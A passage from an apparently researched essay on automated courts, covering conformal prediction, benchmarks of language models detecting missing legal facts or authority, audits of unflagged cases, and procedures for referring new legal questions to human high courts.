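With 999 calibration cases and an error rate of 10 percent, the cut-off is the 900th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes any outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30 percent. A claim with a 90 percent chance of success gets a set with one answer, and a claim with a 60 percent chance gets two. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) uses these sets to sort human rights cases. The system proceeds if the set has one answer, and a person reviews the case if it has two. Saka sets a separate cut-off for each outcome so that the more common outcome doesn't dominate.

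The method is attractive because its guarantee holds however poor the model is. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the set contains the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But this does not ensure that novel cases reach a person. Suppose the model predicts past outcomes so well that both of Saka's cut-offs fall below 0.5. No set can then contain two answers, since the two probabilities add up to one. If neither answer passes, Saka's system adds the likelier one and proceeds. An accurate program with a loose error rate would therefore send no cases to a person.

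The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25. In the hypothetical court, an error rate of 10 percent would allow 100,000 wrong sets a year, and all 500 novel cases could be among them. Barber and colleagues show that a court can keep the error rate at or below $\alpha$ within any group that makes up a share $\delta$ of its cases by using an overall error rate of $\alpha\delta$. For a group of one case in 2,000, the court would have to lower its overall error rate from 10 percent to 0.005 percent. It would then need at least 19,999 calibration cases to get a usable cut-off, and the cut-off would be so cautious that a great many routine cases would get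 two answers. Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better without making assumptions about the data.

### When past cases stop being a guide

Conformal prediction assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in society or law breaks this assumption. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) tests the standard method on Australian electricity data. Over a long stretch, the method's prediction ranges contained the true value far less often than the intended 90 percent.

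That work also limits how much protection a court can lose. Give each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, perhaps higher for recent cases. Then

$$\text{coverage gap}\le\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{TV}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

The coverage gap is how far coverage falls below the promised level. $Z$ is the sequence of old cases followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and old case $i$ swapped. The distance $d_{TV}$ runs from 0, if the swap doesn't change the probabilities, to 1, if the swapped and original sequences can always be told apart.

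Suppose 500 of 1,000 calibration cases predate a change in the law and have a distance of 0.2 each, while the other 500 have a distance of 0. With equal weights, the gap could reach about 10 percentage points, so a promised 90 percent might be only 80. Cutting the weight of the old cases to 0.1 reduces the possible gap to under 2 points, but only because 500 cases decided under the new law already exist. When the question first comes up, all the calibration cases are old, so favouring the most recent ones achieves little.

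An earlier correction, which Barber and colleagues also describe, handles changes in the mix of cases, such as a rise in car accidents. It assumes that the right answer for given facts stays the same, but legal development changes that answer. Statistical tests can detect when a stream of data stops being exchangeable. A court could use them to learn that its caseload had changed, but not which rule needed attention.

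If a court calibrates its software on recent rulings that the software mostly wrote, the rulings will match its predictions. The calibration scores will look excellent even if what the law ought to be has changed. To detect such a change, the court would need a continuing supply of cases that people had decided independently of the software.

### Checklists of legal requirements

Another approach starts from the law instead of statistics. Expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s turned statutes into decision trees and stopped when a required fact was missing. They suited clear tests, such as a requirement of twenty weeks of employment, but experts had to translate each provision by hand, and the systems worked poorly when the law changed. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) revives the method with language models for unemployment insurance in Colorado.

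In their system, SPEC, one model lists the requirements $R$ from statutes, official guides and case law. A second compares each requirement with the facts $F$ in the file, and a third checks the comparison and can overturn it. The system then looks at the set of gaps:

$$G=\{r\in R : r \text{ is not satisfied by the facts } F\}$$

If a requirement that matters to the outcome lacks support, the system stops and lists what a person needs to find out; otherwise, it decides the case. In one example, a worker quit within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Under Colorado's rules, the cut must have been unreasonable and the worker must have objected to it. The file includes the usual local pay, $32 to $38, but doesn't show whether the worker objected or whether colleagues took the same cut, so a careful official would ask before ruling.

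This improves on language models that guess, and it tells the person why they received the case. But Afane and colleagues designed SPEC for missing facts and set aside doubts about what a rule means. Its list of requirements also comes from existing law. In MacPherson's case, a 1915 checklist would have covered whether he bought the car from its maker and, if not, whether the product was of a kind made to injure or destroy. The file contained both facts, so nothing was missing and the system would have ruled against him.

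A court could add items to the list about the law itself. One could check whether any authority covers the case, which could catch questions that existing law doesn't answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests something close to this, namely whether models abstain when the legal authority they need is missing. Another item could check whether the decisions behind a rule are still consistent with each other, to catch answers that should change. A language model could flag that courts had applied the exception to a coffee urn but not to a car, which is close to Cardozo's own reasoning. But most rules have some awkward precedent behind them, and a model prompted to look for tension will find it in many routine cases.

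### Fifty thousand files for 400 cases

With any method, false alarms matter a great deal when novel cases are rare. Suppose a flag catches 80 percent of the hypothetical court's 500 novel cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of its 999,500 routine ones. People would then review 50,375 files, of which 400 are novel, and the flag would miss the other 100 novel cases. Reviewers would find one novel case in every 126 files, compared with one in 2,000 without a flag. At ten minutes each, reading the flagged files would take about 8,400 hours, which is work for five people, while reading every file would take a hundred people.

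Setting the threshold to flag more cases means missing fewer novel ones but reading more cases. The table shows the same flag at different thresholds. The rates outside the 5 percent row are based on the assumption that the scores of novel and routine cases follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Routine cases flagged | Novel cases flagged | Files sent to people | Share of those files that are novel | Novel cases missed | Hours of reading |
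|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% (475) | 200,375 | 0.2% | 25 | 33,400 |
| 5% | 80% (400) | 50,375 | 0.8% | 100 | 8,400 |
| 1% | 56% (280) | 10,275 | 2.7% | 220 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 27% (135) | 1,135 | 12% | 365 | 190 |

At the 5 percent setting, finding each novel case takes about 21 hours of reading. Loosening the threshold to 20 percent finds 75 more, at about 333 hours each. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the law at stake, since one new rule on product injuries may affect far more people than the case that produced it. Once a novel case is found, someone with the power to change the law still has to answer the question it raises.

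These rates are generous, because they imply that the software would score a randomly chosen novel case as more novel than a randomly chosen routine one about 96 percent of the time. When Doku trained a classifier to pick out exceptional cases among film ratings, the comparable figure on new data was about 62 percent. A flag that weak would catch only about 56 of the 500 novel cases for roughly the same amount of reading. A court would need to test a flag on legal cases to know which figure is closer to its actual performance.

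The law can change if the flag catches just one of the cases that raise a new question. If five people bring the same new question and the flag has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each, the chance of missing all five is about 1 in 3,000. But the chances aren't independent if the cases have similar facts, because similar facts produce similar scores, so the flag may well miss all five and the next fifty.

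The court also can't see which novel cases the software misses. At the 5 percent setting, the software leaves 949,625 cases unflagged, and 100 of them, about one in 9,500, are novel. A judge reading unflagged files at random would need most of a working year to find one.

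## How well novelty flags work on legal cases

Researchers have tested flags on legal cases, but for things that are easier to label than novelty. Some tests measure whether software can flag its own answers when they are likely to be wrong. Others measure whether it can detect a missing legal authority or fact, or predict which rulings will matter later.

### Predicting violations of human rights

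Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested the sorting system described earlier on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The software predicted from the facts of each case whether the court had found at least one violation. After tuning, it was right in 96.8 percent of the cases it decided itself. Of the cases it would have got wrong, it sent 96.3 percent to people.

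However, the tuned system decided only 14 percent of the cases and left the other 86 percent to people. Sending people a random 86 percent of the cases would have caught about 86 percent of the errors. The court had also found a violation in 89.8 percent of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have got only about 10 percent wrong. Going by Saka's figures, the software would have got about 14 percent wrong if it had decided every case.

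The tuned system behind the headline result must have relied on the study's simpler model, which uses the frequency of words and two-word phrases, because the language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored only a balanced sample of 200 cases. On that sample, the language models ranked cases by the likelihood of a violation about as well as the simpler model did. When Saka based the flag on the language models' own overall probabilities, the models decided 51 to 59 percent of the cases, and the flag caught about 68 percent of their errors.

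Saka aimed for at least 95 percent accuracy on each outcome among the cases the software decided. The software missed that target for the rarer outcome, no violation, in 46 percent of trials because too few such cases were available to set a reliable threshold. Novel cases in the hypothetical court are about 200 times rarer than no-violation cases were in this test.

One of Saka's examples shows why a flag for errors differs from a flag for novelty. An elderly man asked his national courts to recognise him as a child's father. They rejected the claim as too late without considering his reasons for the delay or the child's interests. Claude Opus put the probability of a violation at 70 percent, and the human rights court did find one, as it had repeatedly done when rigid time limits defeated family claims. Only the first such case raised a new question, but a test that records only "violation"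 or "no violation" can't distinguish it from later cases with similar facts.

Santosh and colleagues ran an earlier test on the same court's cases in 2024, using much smaller models than today's. The larger models were more accurate but overconfident, and the largest model's confidence was especially unreliable for rights that the court rarely finds violated. Among the smaller models trained on legal texts, the one trained without this court's judgments was best at detecting its own mistakes. If the same holds for current models, training software heavily on one court's past rulings could make the software's novelty flag less reliable.

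Both studies took the facts from the court's judgments, and courts often finalise that text after they know the outcome, so its wording can reveal the result. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) identified the 4 percent of textual features that revealed the result in UK employment tribunal decisions. A model trained on those features alone outperformed human experts. A flag in an automated court would have to work from the parties' filings, which contain no such hints.

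A newer paper, *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), tests how well models predict the amount the European court will award for non-financial harm. Errors were larger on cases unlike those in the training period, and roughly doubled on a set chosen to be challenging. But language models that had not been trained on the task also did worse on the unfamiliar cases, so those cases may simply be harder. A flag that responds to difficulty would send people many complicated cases that raise no new legal question.

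### When an authority or a fact is missing

Some cases are novel because no existing authority answers the question. The closest test of this is Demir's *Commit or Abstain?*, which uses passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, but the description of that case's holding, or ruling on the law, has been removed. The model has to pick the right holding from five options or answer that none fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" became the right answer.

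Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, did worst. All were small or inexpensive models. Demir ran five of them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, and GPT-4o-mini has no reasoning setting. The results therefore don't show how the strongest models would do at higher reasoning settings.

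Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30 percent of the altered items. It also abstained on 26 percent of the items that had a correct answer, compared with 4 percent for Gemini. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, but unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

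Demir's test is easier than the task a court would need its software to do. In the test, the right holding exists, and the model only has to detect that it is missing from a short list. To find a question that no court has answered, software would have to search the case law and determine that nothing in it settles the point.

Afane and colleagues tested whether four AI systems notice missing facts. They wrote 250 questions based on the Colorado labour department's training materials for officials who decide unemployment claims, which the department gave them. In 56 percent of the questions, they withheld at least one fact that an official would need, so the right response was to ask for more information. The systems received the relevant law and a standard prompt. They were right on 15 percent of the incomplete questions on average, compared with 84 to 90 percent of the complete ones. Claude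 Sonnet 4.5 declared the worker ineligible on 68 percent of the incomplete questions, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

Telling the models to look for gaps made some of them too cautious. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 30 to 90 percent on undecidable questions but fell from 85 to 68 percent on complete ones. SPEC, the checklist system described earlier, scored 89 percent on both kinds. Much of SPEC's gain came from a separate model that checked the work, and without it accuracy on undecidable questions fell to 70 percent.

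The table applies the rates from these tests to the hypothetical court's million cases. This assumes that each flag finds novel cases as well as it found its actual target, and that reading a file takes ten minutes.

| Flag | What it looked for | Novel cases caught, out of 500 | Files sent to people | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saka's tuned system | Its own errors | 481 | 860,000 | 143,000 |
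| Jev | Missing authority | 350 | 262,000 | 44,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Missing authority | 311 | 42,000 | 7,000 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | Missing facts | 450 | Up to 320,000 | Up to 53,000 |
| SPEC | Missing facts | 445 | Up to 110,000 | Up to 18,000 |

The last two rows give upper limits because some mistakes on complete questions were wrong answers, not referrals. Gemini's row is fairly close to the flag assumed earlier, which caught 400 novel cases and required 8,400 hours of reading. But the assumption behind the table is generous. Afane and colleagues created their gaps by deleting facts from complete stories, and warn that in real files people may disagree about which facts matter legally. Novel cases are often about that disagreement. For example, Cardozo and Bartlett knew the same facts about the wheel but disagreed about whether it mattered that MacPherson had bought the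 car from a dealer.

### Predicting which rulings will matter

In *From Citations to Criticality*, Stern, Kawamura and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a ruling's later importance. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court publishes a small share of its rulings separately as "leading decisions" because they influence how courts interpret the law. Stern and colleagues trained models on cases from 2002 to 2015 and tested them on cases from 2018 to 2022. Of the 26,239 test cases that included the facts, 950 (3.6 percent) had become leading decisions.

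They measured success with macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines the share of decisions with that label that a model finds and the share of its picks that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the scores for leading and ordinary decisions, so both count equally. A program that labels everything "ordinary" scores about 98 on ordinary decisions and 0 on leading ones, for an average of 49. The best model reached 58 from the facts alone and 71 from the court's reasoning. If its score on ordinary decisions stayed near 97, its score on leading decisions was about 19 from the facts and 45 from the reasoning.

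These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best models were small ones trained for the task, and the only large language models tested, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, scored below 49 on a smaller sample. A current model would probably do better. But the gap between 58 and 71 matters for any flag, because a court's reasoning exists only after a judge has worked through the case. An automated court would have only the software's own draft reasoning, which would explain how existing law decides the case.

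Importance also differs from novelty. A court may publish a ruling because it states an old rule clearly. A case that raises a good new argument may never become a leading decision if the judges reject or overlook the argument. Stern and colleagues themselves call the task "somewhat artificial".

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a newer test of 13 language models on Korean judicial work, includes a task closer to a judge's first reading of a file. The models decide whether a statement correctly identifies the legal issues in a case. Across the test's tasks, they had the most trouble rejecting answers that left out something legally necessary. This is a bad sign for a novelty flag, but the test takes its correct answers from issues that Korean courts had already identified, so it can't show whether a model would notice an issue the judges had missed.

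Software could also look for cases on which judges disagree. In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus (2020) proposes that US appeal courts use past decisions to estimate how likely they are to reverse each ruling they review. An estimate near 50 percent suggests that the law does not settle the outcome, and Copus regards such cases as the best opportunities to develop the law. Like the confidence scores discussed earlier, this method would find unsettled law more easily than settled law that is outdated.

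Brazil's Superior Court of Justice already uses Athos, a tool similar to a novelty flag. According to *projeto athos* (2022), a case study hosted by the country's National Council of Justice, it monitors and groups cases to help the court create new precedents. The law firm BMA says Athos can also identify conflicting rulings by different panels, as well as cases where a binding precedent may need an exception or may no longer hold. It has the advantage of working inside a court whose judges can change the law. To find out what Athos misses, the court would have to examine cases it didn't flag.

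### Reading the cases nobody flagged

A random audit like the one suggested earlier does this directly. People read a sample of the cases that the software decided without a flag. In the earlier example, a flag that catches 80 percent of novel cases leaves 949,625 cases unflagged, 100 of them novel. A sample of 10,000 would contain

$$10{,}000\times\frac{100}{949{,}625}\approx 1.05$$

novel cases on average, and there is about a 35 percent chance that it would contain none at all.

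Finding no novel cases in a sample of 10,000 would not be very reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the flag would miss about 285 novel cases, more than half of the court's 500.

The audit is better at detecting a flag that doesn't work. If the flag picked 5 percent of cases at random, it would miss 475 novel cases, and about five of them would appear in the same sample. One year's audit would therefore usually distinguish a good flag from a useless one, but not a flag that catches 80 percent of novel cases from one that catches 60 percent. Estimating the number of misses to within roughly 40 percent would require finding about 25 of them, which means reading about 240,000 files, or 40,000 hours of work.

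A court could find more of the missed novel cases in the same reading time by choosing some files with scores just below the threshold. Under the earlier table's assumptions, the 150,000 cases closest to the threshold contain 75 of the 100 missed novel cases, so a sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about five. But sampling only near the threshold would miss novel cases that the software scores as completely ordinary, so part of the sample should stay random.

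The readers also have to recognise what they are looking for. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, used experienced lawyers to check a random 5 percent of its cases for legal errors before it issued the decisions. Ho, who also worked on the Colorado test, and three colleagues examined nearly 600,000 of the board's cases from 2003 to 2016. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) reports that the checked decisions were no less likely to be appealed or sent back than the others. When the reviewers found no error and the veteran appealed further, the case still came back to the agency nearly three-quarters of the time.

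The board was reviewing its own decisions, and it counted errors so leniently that it could report accuracy above 90 percent. The office that ran an automated court's software would face the same temptation if it also chose the readers for the audit. Even independent readers might look for rulings that misapplied the law, when the cases that matter most are those in which the software applied it correctly. It would help if they read the file before seeing the ruling and said whether there is a good argument that the law should be different in that case.

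### What a proper test would need

To test a novelty flag directly, researchers would need a collection of cases that were novel when the parties filed them. They could build one by working backwards from known changes in the law. Once a high court has changed a rule, the flag should have caught earlier cases that would have come out differently under the new rule. In Germany, these would include payment notices sent before 2018 to people with second homes. In New York, they would include earlier claims that people injured by a defective product lost because they hadn't bought it from the manufacturer.

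Other records could supply more examples. One US federal appeals court's rules call for publishing an opinion if it "establishes, alters, modifies, clarifies, or explains a rule of law", and Copus reports that federal appeals courts leave almost 90 percent of their decisions unpublished. Publication would be a rough label, because courts clarify rules much more often than they change them.

Citations offer another. *When Common Law Ages* (2024) uses a disruption index to measure how far a ruling displaces the cases it relied on:

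$$D=\frac{n_i-n_j}{n_i+n_j+n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later cases that cite the ruling but none of the cases it cited, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only the older cases. The index runs from −1 to 1. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in US public schools, scores 0.33, while *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the decision that had allowed segregation, scores 0.03. But some important cases score low on citation measures. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) describes research on the EU's Court of Justice in which this happened with some rulings that the court's experts considered important. Researchers would therefore also need lawyers to read the cases and say what was new about them.

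The flag must be tested on cases whose later influence is not in the model's training data. Every current language model has been trained on text about *MacPherson*, so flagging it now would prove nothing. Demir found that the strongest models could pick the right holding about three times out of four from the citation alone. Removing names may not be enough to disguise a famous case, since the crumbling wooden wheel in *MacPherson* is easy to recognise. A safer test would run the flag silently in a court where people still decide every case. Researchers would record its score for each new filing and then wait to see which cases led to a change in the law. That could take five or ten years, but the court could start before it automated anything.

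With 200 novel cases, each raising a different question, and 20,000 routine ones, researchers could measure a catch rate of 80 percent to within about 6 percentage points and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent to within about 0.3. They could then calculate how many files people would have to read given a real court's mix of cases. The routine cases should include some with strange facts and settled law, such as the lighthouse lease, to check that the flag isn't just detecting oddity. Researchers should report results separately for cases where existing law has no answer and cases where its answer ought to change, because the second kind is likely to be much harder to flag. They should also report how many new questions the flag caught at least once, and how soon.

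Human judges should read the same files for comparison, because a flag that misses 40 percent of novel cases may still do better than a busy trial judge. Some of the labels will also be wrong. If a rule should have changed but no court changed it, the test will count the cases under it as routine and treat a flag that caught them as a false alarm. Lawyers could find some of these cases by rereading a sample of the apparent false alarms.

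## Sending new legal questions to a human court

When software flags a case as novel, the case goes to a person who may have no more power to settle the law than the software has. Referral avoids this problem by sending only the question of law to a human court that can settle it for everyone.

The court hearing the case pauses it and sends a higher court the legal question, along with the facts needed to understand it. The higher court answers the question but doesn't decide who wins. The first court then applies the answer to the evidence and decides the case. An automated court could follow the same steps. In 1915, it could have established that MacPherson's wheel was defective and that he had bought the car from a dealer, asked New York's Court of Appeals whether Buick owed such a buyer a duty of care, and then used the answer to rule on his claim. While it waited, it would also have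 had to find other claims that depended on the same question and decide how to handle them.

### Courts that may ask and courts that must

The EU has used this procedure for decades. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets national courts ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what EU law means or whether an act of an EU institution is valid. Any national court may refer such a question if it needs the answer to decide a case, and a court whose decisions can't be appealed must do so. According to training material from EIPA, a European institute for public administration, the national case then stops until the ruling arrives, though the judge can order protective measures in the meantime. The ruling binds the referring court.

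The Court of Justice relies on the referring judge to prepare the question. Szpunar (2025), the court's First Advocate General, writes in the guide *Vade mecum* that a good request sets out the facts and the national law, explains why EU law matters to the outcome and asks precise questions. Some judges also propose an answer, as the court invites them to do (Petrić, 2024).

Under Article 267, an automated court of first instance could normally choose whether to refer a question, because the loser could appeal. Tax offices and other agencies, which have automated the most, could not refer questions at all, because only courts and tribunals can use the procedure. A legislature that borrowed it would therefore have to require referral at the stage of the software's first rulings.

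The Court of Justice has also set out exceptions to that duty. In *CILFIT* (1982), a dispute between wool importers and Italy's health ministry, it held that a national court need not refer a question that is irrelevant to the outcome, one that the Court of Justice has already answered, or one whose answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. It kept these exceptions in *CJEU Case C-561/19* (2021), known as *Consorzio Italian Management*, but required national courts to say which one applied. According to *Cilfit Still Fits*, the judgment also slightly revised the test for an obvious answer.

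*Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026) applied this duty to a court with a heavy caseload. The immigration chamber of the Dutch Council of State gave 11,047 judgments on the merits between 2020 and 2023, 85 percent of them with only summary reasons. A statute let it dismiss an appeal by stating, in a stock paragraph, that the appeal raised no question that mattered for the development of the law. The Council of State said that explaining each refusal to refer would take too much time. The Court of Justice nevertheless required "specific and concrete reasons" whenever a party relies on EU law, even if nobody has asked for a reference. The national court can adopt the lower court's reasons if they cover the point.

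An automated court could easily meet this requirement to explain why a question was not referred, since software can write reasons for every case. Auditors could use those reasons to find the rulings in which the software had classified the answer as obvious, and read those first. But having to explain why a question is not worth referring may make a tired judge reconsider, whereas a language model can produce a fluent explanation for either choice, so its explanation is weaker evidence that the choice was sound.

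A national judge may treat an answer as obvious only if convinced that it would be equally obvious to other countries' top courts and to the Court of Justice. Software could check this more thoroughly than any judge, by searching decisions from every country or by asking several models. Agreement among the models would be weak evidence, though, if they had all been trained on the same decisions.

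The exception for questions already answered causes more problems, although it suits a court whose job is to apply EU law uniformly. Under *CILFIT*, a judge who thinks an old answer has become wrong may refer the question again but has no duty to. An automated court that referred questions only when none of the exceptions applied would send unanswered questions to the human court but keep applying settled rules that had become outdated.

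### A wait of 17 months

Gaudissart, in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, reports that the court registered 580 references in 2025, the most in five years. It closed 561 and had 772 pending at the end of the year. A reference took 16.9 months on average. The court has an urgent procedure but used it in only four cases.

National courts differ widely in how often they refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The court's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) list 54 references from Austria and 17 from France, which has more than seven times as many people. Differences in the cases courts hear can hardly explain a gap this wide, so some of it probably reflects judges' habits. The report's country counts include 65 references that the Court of Justice passed to the General Court.

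Judges also often ask the same question. Italian courts sent 110 references, half of them in February 2025, largely because a wave of asylum cases had raised doubts about what makes a country of origin "safe". Many references raise nothing new. The share of closed cases in which an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the court, gave an opinion fell from 39 to 31 percent in a year. Gaudissart, the court's deputy registrar, attributes the fall mainly to a lack of new points of law, although the figure covers appeals as well as references.

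The EU began moving some references from the Court of Justice to the General Court in October 2024 to reduce the Court of Justice's workload. A press release, *The rules on the transfer from the Court of Justice* (2024), lists six areas: value added tax, excise duties, the customs code, the tariff classification of goods, compensation for delayed or stranded passengers, and emissions trading. Every reference still goes first to the Court of Justice for sorting. The General Court's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* record that 76 references were sorted this way in 2025. The Court of Justice kept nine, some of which raised wider questions such as fundamental rights, and two were dismissed. The first five judgments took 10.9 months on average. If a General Court ruling seriously threatens the consistency of EU law, the First Advocate General has a month to propose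 that the Court of Justice review it.

This divides cases by subject, like the limits on what machines may decide, but sending a case to the wrong court matters less here. If a novel VAT question goes to the General Court, human judges still answer it, and their answer has the same force as one from the Court of Justice.

### Predicting the law of Florida

Federal courts in the United States often have to apply state law. If the state's courts haven't settled a point, a federal court can predict what the state's highest court would decide, or it can ask that court by certifying the question.

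*Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974) began when shareholders of a Florida company sued over share sales made on an inside tip. A federal appeals court in New York found no Florida decision on the point and predicted that Florida would follow a New York ruling that favoured the shareholders. One judge dissented and wanted to send the question to Florida's supreme court. The US Supreme Court returned the case to the appeals court to consider doing so, but left the decision to that court. The appeals court sent the question, and in 1975 the Florida court rejected the New York rule.

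The New York judges had reasoned from the nearest precedents to the most likely answer, as a capable legal model would probably do. Their prediction was reasonable but wrong, because the Florida judges were free to choose a different answer. An automated court that confidently predicts how a high court would rule can be wrong in the same way.

In *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), a police officer injured by an object thrown at a protest in Baton Rouge sued DeRay Mckesson, who had led the protest. A federal appeals court allowed the claim based on its own reading of Louisiana negligence law. The US Supreme Court set that decision aside, holding that the appeals court should first have sent, or "certified", the question to Louisiana's supreme court because the law was uncertain and the answer depended on value judgements and affected free speech. It added that federal courts need not certify every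 unsettled question. The appeals court certified the question in June 2021, and the Louisiana court answered in March 2022 that a protest leader could owe a duty of care in such a case.

A state court can also refuse to answer a federal court's questions. New York's Court of Appeals did so in 2000 in *Tunick v. Safir*, a case about a photographer who wanted to pose nude models on a city street, and the federal court had to decide the case itself. If a human court could refuse an automated court's questions, the software would apply existing law, and the refused question would be lost unless the human court published it.

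The usual conditions for certification also favour questions that no precedent answers. California's court rules, for example, require that there be no controlling precedent, and an outdated precedent is still controlling.

### New, difficult and common

Since 1991, French trial and appeal courts have been able to ask the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, for an opinion on a point of law (*saisine pour avis*). An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale restates the requirement that the question be new, be seriously difficult and arise in many disputes. *L'essentiel de l'organisation juridictionnelle*, a student guide, adds a fourth condition, that no appeal raising the same question is already before that court. It explains that the conditions are strict to keep numbers down, and that the court gives only about ten opinions a year.

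Before asking for an opinion, the judge must tell the parties and collect their comments, according to French Business Law's translation of the procedural rules. The judge then frames the question and pauses the case. The pause lasts up to three months and the opinion doesn't bind anyone, as the teaching site UNJF explains, but the parties can use it to predict how a later appeal would probably end. The Cour de cassation met the three-month limit in its *Avis du 21 octobre 2021* (2021), which answered a question about consumer credit that it had received from the Paris appeal court on 22 July.

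An automated court would be good at one part of this test, because software that holds every file can count the disputes that raise the same point, while a trial judge can only guess. The Cour de cassation is trying to gather this information from human judges. Its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) describes an observatory to which lower courts report the questions before them. Staff identify disputes common to many courts and find the case that is furthest along, so that the Cour de cassation can rule on it quickly. They did this when restaurants in a fast-food chain sued their insurer after the Covid pandemic.

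But requiring that a question arise in many disputes could keep out the first person to raise it. MacPherson would have had trouble meeting that requirement when few people had sued over a defective car.

The Netherlands has a similar procedure, under which lower courts put preliminary questions to the Hoge Raad, its supreme court. The rules for civil questions date from July 2012 and those for tax questions from May 2016, according to the Staatscourant (2017), the Dutch official gazette. The referring judge has to follow the answer. In a case about whether Uber drivers were employees, the Amsterdam appeal court asked how much weight to give to a driver's acting as an entrepreneur. The Hoge Raad replied in February 2025 that no factor ranks above the others.

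The Hoge Raad also handles few preliminary questions. Its factsheet for 2024 lists 20, alongside 4,247 rulings by its 35 judges (Hoge Raad, 2025). The court reports that 11 of its 276 civil rulings in 2025 answered such questions. For a few questions, it needed an answer from the EU's Court of Justice before it could give its own.

### Who writes the question

In all these systems, a judge notices the doubt, selects the facts and words the question. An automated court would have to do these things itself or assign them to someone. The novelty flag is meant to detect the doubt, and a language model could already draft a competent request. Wording the question well is harder, because the wording can determine the answer.

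If the court in MacPherson v. Buick had asked, "Is a car a thing made to injure or destroy?", the answer would have been no and MacPherson would have lost. Cardozo in effect asked whether a maker owes a duty to people it knows will use its product without testing it, if careless work would put their lives at risk. Software that applies the existing rule will tend to use the first question, because the rule is phrased that way.

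Selecting facts carries the same danger, because software that uses existing doctrine to decide which facts are relevant may leave out the one that would persuade a court to change the doctrine. For example, a summary of the boiler case written under the old rule might not have mentioned the buyer's own test, which Cardozo later relied on.

Courts already have some protection against bad questions. Under the French rule, parties comment before the judge asks the question, so MacPherson's lawyer could object to the wording. The answering court can also rewrite the question. In *Remling*, the Dutch judges asked about the interpretation of EU law, and the Court of Justice restated the question to also cover the validity of EU acts. When software sends a question, the human court should have the whole file and the parties' own statements, and should feel free to replace the question. If the software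 proposes an answer, it would be safer to ask it for the best argument on each side, so that the judges don't start from a polished defence of the existing rule.

Human judges also have reasons not to refer questions. A reference delays the case by more than a year, takes work to write and leaves the answer to another court. The Dutch immigration judges were open about wanting to save time. The law firm De Bandt observes in a note on *Consorzio* that national supreme courts have refused to refer questions for reasons outside the three exceptions.

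Somebody has to choose how much doubt triggers a referral. If the agency running the system chooses, it will have the same reasons as the Dutch judges to keep the number of referrals low, even though the software itself has no pride and doesn't get tired. An agency that is a party to the cases, such as a tax office, would have another reason, since a new answer could cost it money. It would be better for the human court that answers the questions to set the threshold. That court has to do the extra work when there are too many referrals and sees the appeals that result from too few, although it too could raise the threshold to protect its own time.

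### If the parties could insist

A rule could let a party demand a reference when a court is reluctant to make one. Under EU law, parties can only suggest a question. In *Remling*, the Court of Justice repeated that the decision to refer is entirely up to the national court.

*Consorzio* suggests how a right to demand references could delay a case. Two Italian contractors wanted to renegotiate the price of a railway contract. Italy's Council of State decided to refer questions to the Court of Justice in November 2016, and the Court answered in April 2018. The contractors then asked for further questions, the Council of State referred again, and the second judgment came in October 2021. The Court of Justice held that a court which has referred once may still have to refer again in the same case, but that national procedural rules can bar questions raised too late. The contractors may well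 have believed in their arguments, but a debtor who only wanted more time could have made the same request.

Suppose the losing side in 1 percent of the hypothetical court's million claims demanded a reference. That would make 10,000 demands a year, about 18 times as many references as the Court of Justice closed in 2025. If each demand paused the case, a debtor could delay paying for 17 months by making one. A human judge could screen the demands first, which would take about 1,700 hours a year at ten minutes each. That is less time than most novelty flags would require, and the screening would catch cases where the law is clear but ought to change, as long as someone involved knew that it should. People without lawyers would seldom demand a reference, so the court would also need its own flag.

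A court can also remove the incentive to delay by ruling at once under existing law, letting the winner collect, and reopening the case if the human court's answer changes the result. This works for disputes over money, but not for an eviction or a deportation, where the court would have to use protective measures instead.

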